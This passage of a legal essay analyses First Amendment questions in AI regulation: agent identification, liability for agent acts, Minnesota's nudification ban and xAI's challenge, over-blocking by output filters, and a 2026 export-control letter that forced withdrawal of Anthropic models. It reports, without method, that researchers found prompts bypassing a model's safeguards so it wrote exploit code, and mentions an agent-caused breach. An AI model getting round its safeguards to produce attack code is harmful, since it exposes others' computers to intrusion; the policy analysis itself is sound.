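Requiring agents to identify themselves to websites would address one of Amazon's main complaints. A compelled-speech challenge to this requirement looks weak, because the identification is a simple fact that one computer sends to another. But the requirement would also make it easier for websites to block agents that journalists use to investigate them. A legislature could reduce this problem by applying the requirement only to agents that log in or make purchases, so that reporters could still use unidentified agents to collect prices from public pages.

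Permission rules could also govern how agents handle passwords. EFF explains that Comet keeps a user's Amazon password on the user's own device. After the user logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a unique string of characters that lets the site recognize the user on later visits. According to Constantin, Amazon says Meta's new assistant, Muse, apparently captures and stores customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon began blocking Muse in September 2026. A law on how agents store credentials would impose a security duty, much like a duty to guard model weights, and would be about as easy to defend.

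A law requiring human approval for high-stakes acts should define those acts by their effects. It could cover payments above a set amount, deletion of business records, and changes to a power station's controls, none of which involves a message to the public. Adding "publishing sensitive content" to the list would make the law more open to challenge on free speech grounds, because officials would have to judge what an agent was about to post.

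The law could require companies to log the commands an agent runs and who approved them, without keeping whole conversations. These logs would help investigators find out whether a user, a developer or a faulty check caused any damage. If officials could read people's conversations with their agents on demand, companies could object under *Patel*, the case about hotel guest registers, and users might stop asking about sensitive subjects.

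### Who is responsible for an agent's acts

The Ninth Circuit's approach in the Amazon case makes sense for a purchase that a user requested. But Eric Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's post, asks what it means for users, whom Amazon might now sue instead. The outcome is even less clear when nobody asked for the act, as in the Hugging Face breach. The CFAA requires a person who intentionally gains access, and such a person may be impossible to find. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

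Negligence law largely avoids that question. The injured company would have to show that the agent's operator failed to take reasonable care, for example by giving it unrestricted internet access during a hacking test. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Such a claim has little to do with free speech, because the harm comes from the break-in.

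SB 53 avoids the question of intent in another way. Its category of harm without meaningful human oversight covers cyberattacks, along with conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Extortion usually consists of words, but states already punish it. At present the category only helps determine what developers must plan for and report. A legislature could use the same definition to make operators pay for the damage, without deciding whether an agent can intend anything or whether its output is speech.

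## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and rules for what models may output

A rule that stops an agent from running a command still lets the model write the command. An output rule instead forbids a model to produce certain text or images, or requires its maker to block them. xAI was already fighting California's training-data law when, on 27 July 2026, it brought the leading American test of an output rule, a suit to stop Minnesota from enforcing a ban on services that make realistic fake nude images of real people.

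### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* took effect on 1 August 2026. It covers pictures altered or generated to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, if a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Anyone who controls a website, app or other service may not "allow" users to make such pictures with it, or make them on a user's behalf. The law also bans advertising such a service.

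The law exempts services that require a user's own technical or artistic skill. A retoucher can therefore make an image by hand in Photoshop without breaking this law, even if xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine, may not generate the same image.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

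The statute does not mention consent or knowledge. A company can be liable even if it prohibits these images, tries to block them and never learns that one got through, and even if the user is the person in the picture. A court could require knowledge by reading "allow" to mean knowingly permit, but Minnesota did not propose that reading when it answered xAI's complaint about strict liability.

The legislature passed the bill with one dissenting vote. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) recounts the testimony of three women whose trusted friend had turned their photographs into pornography. One of the women said he had done the same to more than 80 others. Legislators also heard an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

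### The arguments on each side

xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", as CBS News reported. It accepts that the state may act against fake nudes that people make without the subject's consent, but objects to how much else the law covers. Minnesota took its definition of "intimate part" from its criminal code on sexual assault, which includes the breast and the inner thigh. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who thinks Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. xAI adds shirtless men, medical illustrations, political parody and pictures that nobody but the user ever sees.

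Minnesota first responds that xAI has no free-speech claim to bring, because users create the images and xAI cannot assert the rights of users whom it bans, and sometimes sues, for making them. This argument is stronger for people who want fake pornography than for Tewson, whom xAI has a commercial reason to serve. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights.

The state also argues that it regulates a tool's function. It relies on *Corley* and on a federal appeals court's comparison of software for breaking digital locks with lock picks for breaking into bookshops. (It cites the printable-gun case too, as a holding that the files were not expressive, which the Third Circuit did not decide.)

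The comparison with lock picks is weak. A tool that unlocks a DVD works the same way whatever film is on the disc, but whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law depends on what the picture shows. The law does not apply if Grok adds a coat to a photograph. After *Chiles*, a court is unlikely to accept that the word "tool" makes this a rule about conduct. The skill exemption helps the state somewhat, because it suggests that Minnesota objects to how easily these pictures can be made and not only to the pictures themselves. But it also exempts equally humiliating images made by skilled people.

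Minnesota has a stronger argument for targeting the companies. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, and a removal law helps only after someone finds the images. The state compares such laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak.

The state's defence of the law's breadth is less convincing. It says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but this does not explain whom the state protects by forbidding a tool to make one for her. Minnesota could argue that a company has no reliable way to check consent. The state also argues that a satirist may turn a politician into a shirtless strongman as long as he does not use an automatic tool, and then that the law exempts all parody because parody is not believable. The second argument fails for satire that looks like a photograph and is absurd only because of what it shows.

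xAI still has a difficult case. It asked the court to block the whole law before anyone had enforced it, and under *Moody* it must therefore show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. xAI's own figures help the state here. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. It gave no comparable count of the lawful images the ban would stop.

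### The refusal of an injunction and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and Frank reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared such harm. The governor had signed the bill on 7 May, almost three months before the first ruling. Frank also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

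Mike Masnick of Techdirt accused the judge of fixating on timing while ignoring the law's bad drafting. His criticism has some support in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), where the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury.

Frank had a more recent ruling to draw on from his own appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court let Minnesota keep enforcing a law on election deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. But xAI waited less than three months and sued before the nudification ban took effect. The state's better point is that companies challenging its ban on prediction markets, which had the same effective date, sued early enough for a judge to rule before August.

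On 9 September Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026). The Eighth Circuit suspended it on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such a request, so the judges probably took xAI's arguments seriously, but the order does not settle any legal question. No decision on the appeal itself was known by early December 2026.

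### State of mind and over-blocking

A rule on what models may output has to describe the forbidden material, which makes it hard to defend as content-neutral. It also affects material it does not forbid, because no filter perfectly separates lawful requests from unlawful ones. By contrast, a duty to guard model weights applies whatever the model writes, and an incident report describes something that has already happened.

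Suppose users of an image tool try 10,000 times a month to undress someone in a picture, and the company's filter stops 99.9 percent of the attempts. The ten that succeed carry a combined maximum penalty of $5 million under Minnesota's law. If the law required only reasonable care, the company could argue that its filter was good enough. Strict liability rules out that defence, so the company has a strong incentive to tighten the filter until it also blocks swimwear advertisements and pictures of breastfeeding. The company loses little by blocking any one of these lawful pictures, and the user has no claim against it.

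Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, thinks xAI has strong arguments. His first reason, reported in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), is that the company is liable whether or not it knew of the use "or even tried to stop the use", which could discourage it from offering the technology at all. He thought the law's lack of a consent requirement probably mattered even more. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), Kosseff suggests that the appeal may clarify the First Amendment's limits on regulating AI. According to the article's summary, it may also settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable.

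The main precedent on his side is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, but the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Minnesota can distinguish the case because its penalties are civil and Grok makes the picture, whereas a bookseller only stocks what others have written. But xAI cannot inspect every image in advance, just as the bookseller could not read every book.

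Minnesota replies that xAI evidently knows how to identify and count the illegal uses, and cannot deliberately ignore them. That would be a good argument for holding xAI liable under a law that required knowledge or recklessness, but it does not explain why the law should treat a careful company the same way.

How much xAI would have to block is in dispute. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before Frank ruled. The attorney general points to a declaration in which xAI said it could switch off the relevant editing feature selectively. If xAI can do that without disabling much else, the over-blocking argument is weaker.

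Rozenshtein sees the same incentive in Minnesota's election deepfake law. He told Fortune that its criminal penalties encourage social media companies to remove "anything that might be a deepfake". FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) extends the objection to AI developers, who may suppress lawful outputs or restrict what their models can do.

### What can save an output rule

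A legislature can best protect an output rule by limiting it to material that is already unlawful. Child pornography and obscenity fall outside the First Amendment, so a ban on generating them is unlikely to be struck down under strict scrutiny. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic sexual images of children who do not exist, but did not rule on images that alter a picture of a real child. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over an image with a minor's face pasted onto an adult's body, but only after applying strict scrutiny. Minnesota's law covers only identifiable people, which makes it less vulnerable to a challenge based on *Ashcroft*.

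Minnesota's law on sharing real intimate pictures offered a model for regulating fake nudes of adults. The state's supreme court upheld that law under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020). As Techdirt explains, the law required that the person share the picture intentionally and without the subject's consent, exempted protected speech such as journalism, and covered only private matters. Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake law also has a consent requirement, and it applies only to someone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

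A knowledge requirement is harder to write for a company that runs a model than for a person who posts a picture, because nobody at the company sees most outputs. If the law required actual knowledge of a particular image, a company could avoid liability by not looking. A legislature could instead make a company liable if it ignored specific warnings or recklessly disregarded evidence that its filter was failing. It could also protect companies that maintain a reasonable filter. Each of these approaches would weaken the incentive to block lawful pictures, and a service that advertises that it can undress anyone would still be liable.

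### Refusing help with break-ins, or testing and monitoring for them

If a legislature adapted Minnesota's wording to hacking, it would forbid developers to "allow" a user to obtain code for breaking into a computer. Much of that code would be lawful to write and to use. Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks, and teachers show students how attacks work. An illegal intrusion may use identical code, and it is illegal because the computer's owner has not given permission. A model usually cannot check for permission, just as an image tool cannot check for a subject's consent. Facing a $500,000 penalty for each mistake, a developer would be wise to refuse most questions about security, including those from a hospital trying to repair its software.

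This rule would also be harder to defend than Minnesota's in one respect. Many nudified images fall into categories that governments may ban outright, but instructions for finding software flaws do not. The state would have to rely on cases like *Giboney* and *Rice*, which concern words closely tied to a crime or written to assist one. But the state could point to greater physical danger if the rule covered only attacks on hospitals or power stations.

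A duty to test a model's hacking ability and watch for attacks has the same purpose, but the developer can comply without making the model refuse anything. Small wording changes can remove that advantage, as these invented clauses show.

| A developer must... | Compliance depends on | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| not allow users to obtain code that could be used for a break-in | what the model writes | High |
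| not knowingly help a user break into a computer without permission | what the developer knew and what the user planned | Low to moderate |
| test whether the model can carry out break-ins, and keep the results | whether the developer ran the tests | Very low |
| test the model until it refuses 99 percent of questions about break-ins | what the model writes | High |
| watch for accounts that are attacking computers, and cut them off | what the accounts do | Low |
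| watch for users who ask about hacking, and suspend them | what people ask | High |

The clause with the 99 percent target would force the developer to block a kind of answer, even though it reads like a technical standard. A vague duty to "mitigate" whatever the tests reveal could have the same effect if an agency accepted only refusals as mitigation. For a similar reason, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement for reports on online risks to children. A safer clause would let the developer choose among precautions, such as checking which customers do security work, limiting the model's access to tools, or alerting the owner of a computer under attack.

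Testing and monitoring also protect people less directly. A developer could run every test, record an alarming result and release the model anyway, and a monitor may notice an attack only after it has begun. Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the monitoring duty would have to be limited to copies the developer controls, a limit that legislators added to SB 1047.

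## Federal intervention in the release of frontier models in June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models by sending it a private letter that took effect immediately and did not explain what was wrong with the models. The letter relied on export law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. A customer sued, but the case ended before any judge ruled. Minnesota, by contrast, published its ban on nudification tools, so xAI could challenge the wording in court before anyone enforced it.

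### The order, the letter and the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they could choose together with officials. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or specify when everyone else gets the model.

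The order also disclaims any mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a stark contradiction between that disclaimer and what the Commerce Department did ten days later. The criticism is reasonable as policy, but the disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorizes and does not remove any power officials already had under the export laws.

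Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

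On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The requirement covered people in the United States on work or student visas, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, would halt nearly all new releases.

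A second letter, on 26 June, let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. By then, Anthropic had addressed the risks that led to the shutdown, according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI went along with this as a short-term step but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default.

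Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. In a post quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI received the go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

Fable returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A statute requiring that filter would have been an output rule, open to the objections about over-blocking that xAI raised in Minnesota. The filter instead came out of negotiations over a licence, so a user whose request it blocks has no statute to challenge.

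### A licence requirement by letter

The legal device is an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something not on the public list of controlled goods and technology. Licence requirements normally come from that list, which Commerce changes by publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, often before publishing broader restrictions.

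Lutnick cited as his authority a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that reaches every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The requirement covers people with no obvious connection to military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer fixing bugs in Toronto.

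The 2018 act also describes a process for several agencies to jointly identify emerging technologies, with a chance for the public to comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He was comparing the letter with ordinary licence applications, so his answer does not show whether anyone had carried out the act's process.

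### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

An export licence is needed only if something is exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when somebody uses Fable. A control on weights would therefore have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

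The letter covered use of the model, where the government's position is weaker. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases anything in this sense, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, the department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on the department's website.

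In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. If Commerce already had that power, it would not seem to need the bill. (This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power that already exists.)

Commerce would probably reply by citing distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of the model, providing them starts to resemble transferring technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is also possible but laborious. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The distillation argument also applies much better to a customer who sends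 millions of automated queries than to one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could rely on the models' outputs instead. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include hacking tools. Instructions that Fable writes for such a tool might qualify as technology, and they reach the person who asked for them. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models rather than for particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

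The outputs theory would also weaken the government's position under the First Amendment. Commerce would have to argue that a model's answer is information passing to a person, and then explain why banning that transfer does not restrict speech. Commerce could better answer the free-speech objection by describing Fable as a machine that people operate remotely. But that description makes the model a service, and under the department's own opinions, remote services are outside export control. The government would probably struggle to make both arguments in one case.

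### Exceptions for published software and informational materials

Two exceptions in American trade law protect the free exchange of information, and opponents of the letter looked to both.

The Harvard essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exemption for published software and technology, which covers only what the public can get without limits on passing it on. The exemption seems a poor fit because, although Anthropic's statement describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, none of them could download it or share a copy. A company that posted the weights of an equally capable model online would have a better claim to the exemption, as it would have had under 4E091, the rescinded category for model weights.

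The other exception is the Berman Amendment of 1988. It bars the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions, to regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this limit when he suspended a ban on new downloads of TikTok. A chatbot's written answers could plausibly count as informational materials too.

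The main obstacle is that the amendment limits the sanctions statute, while Lutnick invoked the export statute, which has no such clause. The Treasury Department also reads the exception as covering only material that already exists, and a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. A user could reply that the TikTok ban also mostly affected videos that nobody had made yet.

### The users' free-speech claims

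EFF compared the Commerce letter with the controls on encryption software that it had fought in the 1990s. It argued that freedom of expression requires access to tools like language models, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them on one company without clear standards. It also accepted that the security risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

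EFF's comparison with encryption is weaker than its complaint about standards. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code for other programmers to read, whereas Anthropic did not want to publish Fable's code. The letter took away a service but did not stop anyone from publishing anything, so the free-speech claim has to rest mostly on the rights of the people who used the service.

The best argument for people who lost access is the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Lamont*, a case about communist mail. This argument would not help all of them, because the Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer in Toronto probably has none either, but an American user does, and a foreign student living in Boston generally does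 too.

The government could reply to the American users that the letter never barred them and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic had no other way to comply and wanted that result. It cites an Axios report in which an official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A court that accepted this account would have to treat Americans' loss of access as part of the order rather than as an accident.

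The users would also have to explain what they had lost. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so no subject or opinion became harder to read about. EFF would say that losing the best tool matters in itself, and the ink-tax case partly supports this, because Minnesota's tax burdened newspapers without targeting their opinions. But a court would probably find that a two-and-a-half-week shutdown, with close substitutes on sale, was a much lighter burden than seizing a newspaper.

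### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

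Legion's claims were based on statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the export act and the emergency-powers act and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agency decisions. It also argued that no existing export category covers access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion raised free speech mainly by claiming that Fable's answers are informational materials.

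Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. A court usually has nothing left to order once a plaintiff gets back what it lost, and a withdrawn complaint sets no precedent on exports or speech. Legion could have tried to continue, since judges sometimes decide a case after the government backs down if it could easily do the same thing again. Kessler's testimony in July would have helped Legion make that argument, because he told the House committee that his bureau still has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

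In remarks quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer called the case a test of whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". These objections concern procedure and would apply equally to an order against a model that designs proteins.

A future plaintiff may have to rely more on the Constitution. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export act from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which would have been a serious problem for Legion's APA claims. Such exemptions do not normally stop a court from hearing constitutional claims, so a company in Legion's position would have good reason to add a First Amendment claim.

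### The government's case

Kessler testified that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides showed that Fable's safeguards could fail and that the result was a working cyber weapon. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when the company refused, they reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort.

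On this account, the government objected to what the model could do to other people's computers. Nobody in the administration is known to have complained about an opinion Fable expressed. Unlike Minnesota's law on nude images, the letter did not describe any forbidden content. The government could cite *O'Brien* for a security interest unrelated to any message, and *Corley* for the point that a state may restrict software because of what it makes a computer do.

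The evidence only partly supports that argument. Anthropic says the reported technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. A person reading the answer would learn where the flaws were, so after *Chiles* a court might decide that the government was worried at least partly about what people would learn.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, Commerce would have had to show that the danger was real and that its order reduced it. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If that is right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them very little.

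Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, and the government may hold classified evidence that contradicts them. The company also describes Mythos 5 as better at exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so an official might reasonably see a small failure of Fable's safeguards as a warning of a larger one. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive branch's judgment about a national-security danger. A court would probably have done the same here, at least for the first few weeks.

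### What a court would have had to decide

A judge would most likely have started with the export statute, because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them. If answering a prompt is not an export, the letter was unlawful regardless of the First Amendment. The judge would have needed to consider the First Amendment only if Commerce won on that point. The questions would then have been whether the First Amendment covers using a model, whether the letter restricted that use because of content, and whether requiring a company to get a licence before serving its customers is a prior restraint. *Stagg*, in which a law firm failed to overturn the licence rules for technical data, would have helped the government on the prior restraint question.

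Much would then have depended on the form of the order. If Commerce had published a rule requiring a licence for remote access to any model that scores above a stated level on a stated hacking test, a judge could have compared the rule with its purpose, and a developer could have found out how to comply. Mayer Brown notes that the department could publish such a control in 0Y521, an existing holding category on the export list. The letter to Anthropic contained no threshold, so the company had to learn in meetings what would satisfy the officials who had sent it. Courts are wary of licensing requirements without standards whenever speech is involved, because officials can use them to punish critics undetected.

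It also matters that the letter named one company, because courts examine motive when a person claims that an official singled them out in retaliation for speech. The Court refused to consider motive in *O'Brien*, but that case concerned a general law. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrating the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Remarks like Hegseth's could count for much more against an order like this one than against a general law.

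Another, innocent explanation is that Anthropic had just released what may have been the strongest hacking model on the market, and the reported bypass concerned that model. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which makes it harder to argue that officials cared only about Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own.

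The government can reasonably defend acting quickly and in secret, because writing a rule takes months and a public account of how to get past Fable's safeguards would have helped attackers. These reasons justify a confidential letter for a short time, but they do not explain why no published rule followed. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policies increasingly reach companies through private letters. Kessler, answering another member, said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

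### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group also wanted to know which companies take part in the framework and what its legal authority is. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

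On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It claimed exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The last exemption does not normally cover a policy that an agency has adopted and is applying, so its use is surprising if the seven pages are the final text. No ruling on the withheld records was known by early December.

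If the framework only sets out how the government tests hacking ability and protects the models it borrows, there would be little basis for a free-speech challenge. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what models say as a condition of release. There is no evidence that they have, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the terms are secret. The companies that know the terms have little reason to complain, since they need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A customer left off the list for GPT-5.6 would have had no government order to show a judge, because the company had chosen to comply with a request.

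## Proposals to license frontier models and classify AI research

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement without published standards. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Some critics of the letter want Congress to replace such orders with a licensing law. Rozenshtein asks for meaningful standards and a defined process. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

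Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, analyses licences for frontier models and secrecy rules for AI research, two proposals that go beyond any American AI statute now in force. He thinks both could survive in court if Congress designs them carefully, though he expects the secrecy rules to be harder to defend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researcher Aaron Scher supervised the paper, calls it a starting point because constitutional law is outside its team's expertise.

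### Where a licence could apply

A law could, for example, require a company to get permission before training a model with 10^27 operations, selling access to it over the internet, or publishing its weights.

- Before training: the company describes the planned run, how it will guard the weights and how it will contain the model during tests. It may not start until officials approve.
- Before access over the internet: officials test the finished model, and the company may not offer it to customers until it passes. The company can still repair or withdraw the model later.
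- Before release of the weights: officials also test what the model does after someone has stripped out its safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can try this. A mistake here is permanent.

### Court orders against publication

In the 1920s a Minnesota court shut down the *Saturday Press*, a newspaper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. State law let judges permanently stop any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" paper. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4, reasoning that the officials could sue for libel afterwards. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as letting a government at war stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

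The Nixon administration tried to use that opening in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers won 6–3 in *New York Times v. United States*. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The standard lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice White joined. It would allow an order only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark goes a little too far in treating this as the Court's own test, but it is a fair guide to what a government would have to prove.

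Several justices also stressed that Congress had never authorized such orders. A statute would remove that objection, though not the burden of proof.

### Licences and permits from officials

Under a licensing law, the speaker has to ask an official first, and silence from the official means no. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved it, and convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and listed the safeguards a censorship law needs:

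1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
2. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only keep things as they are.
3. The court must decide promptly.

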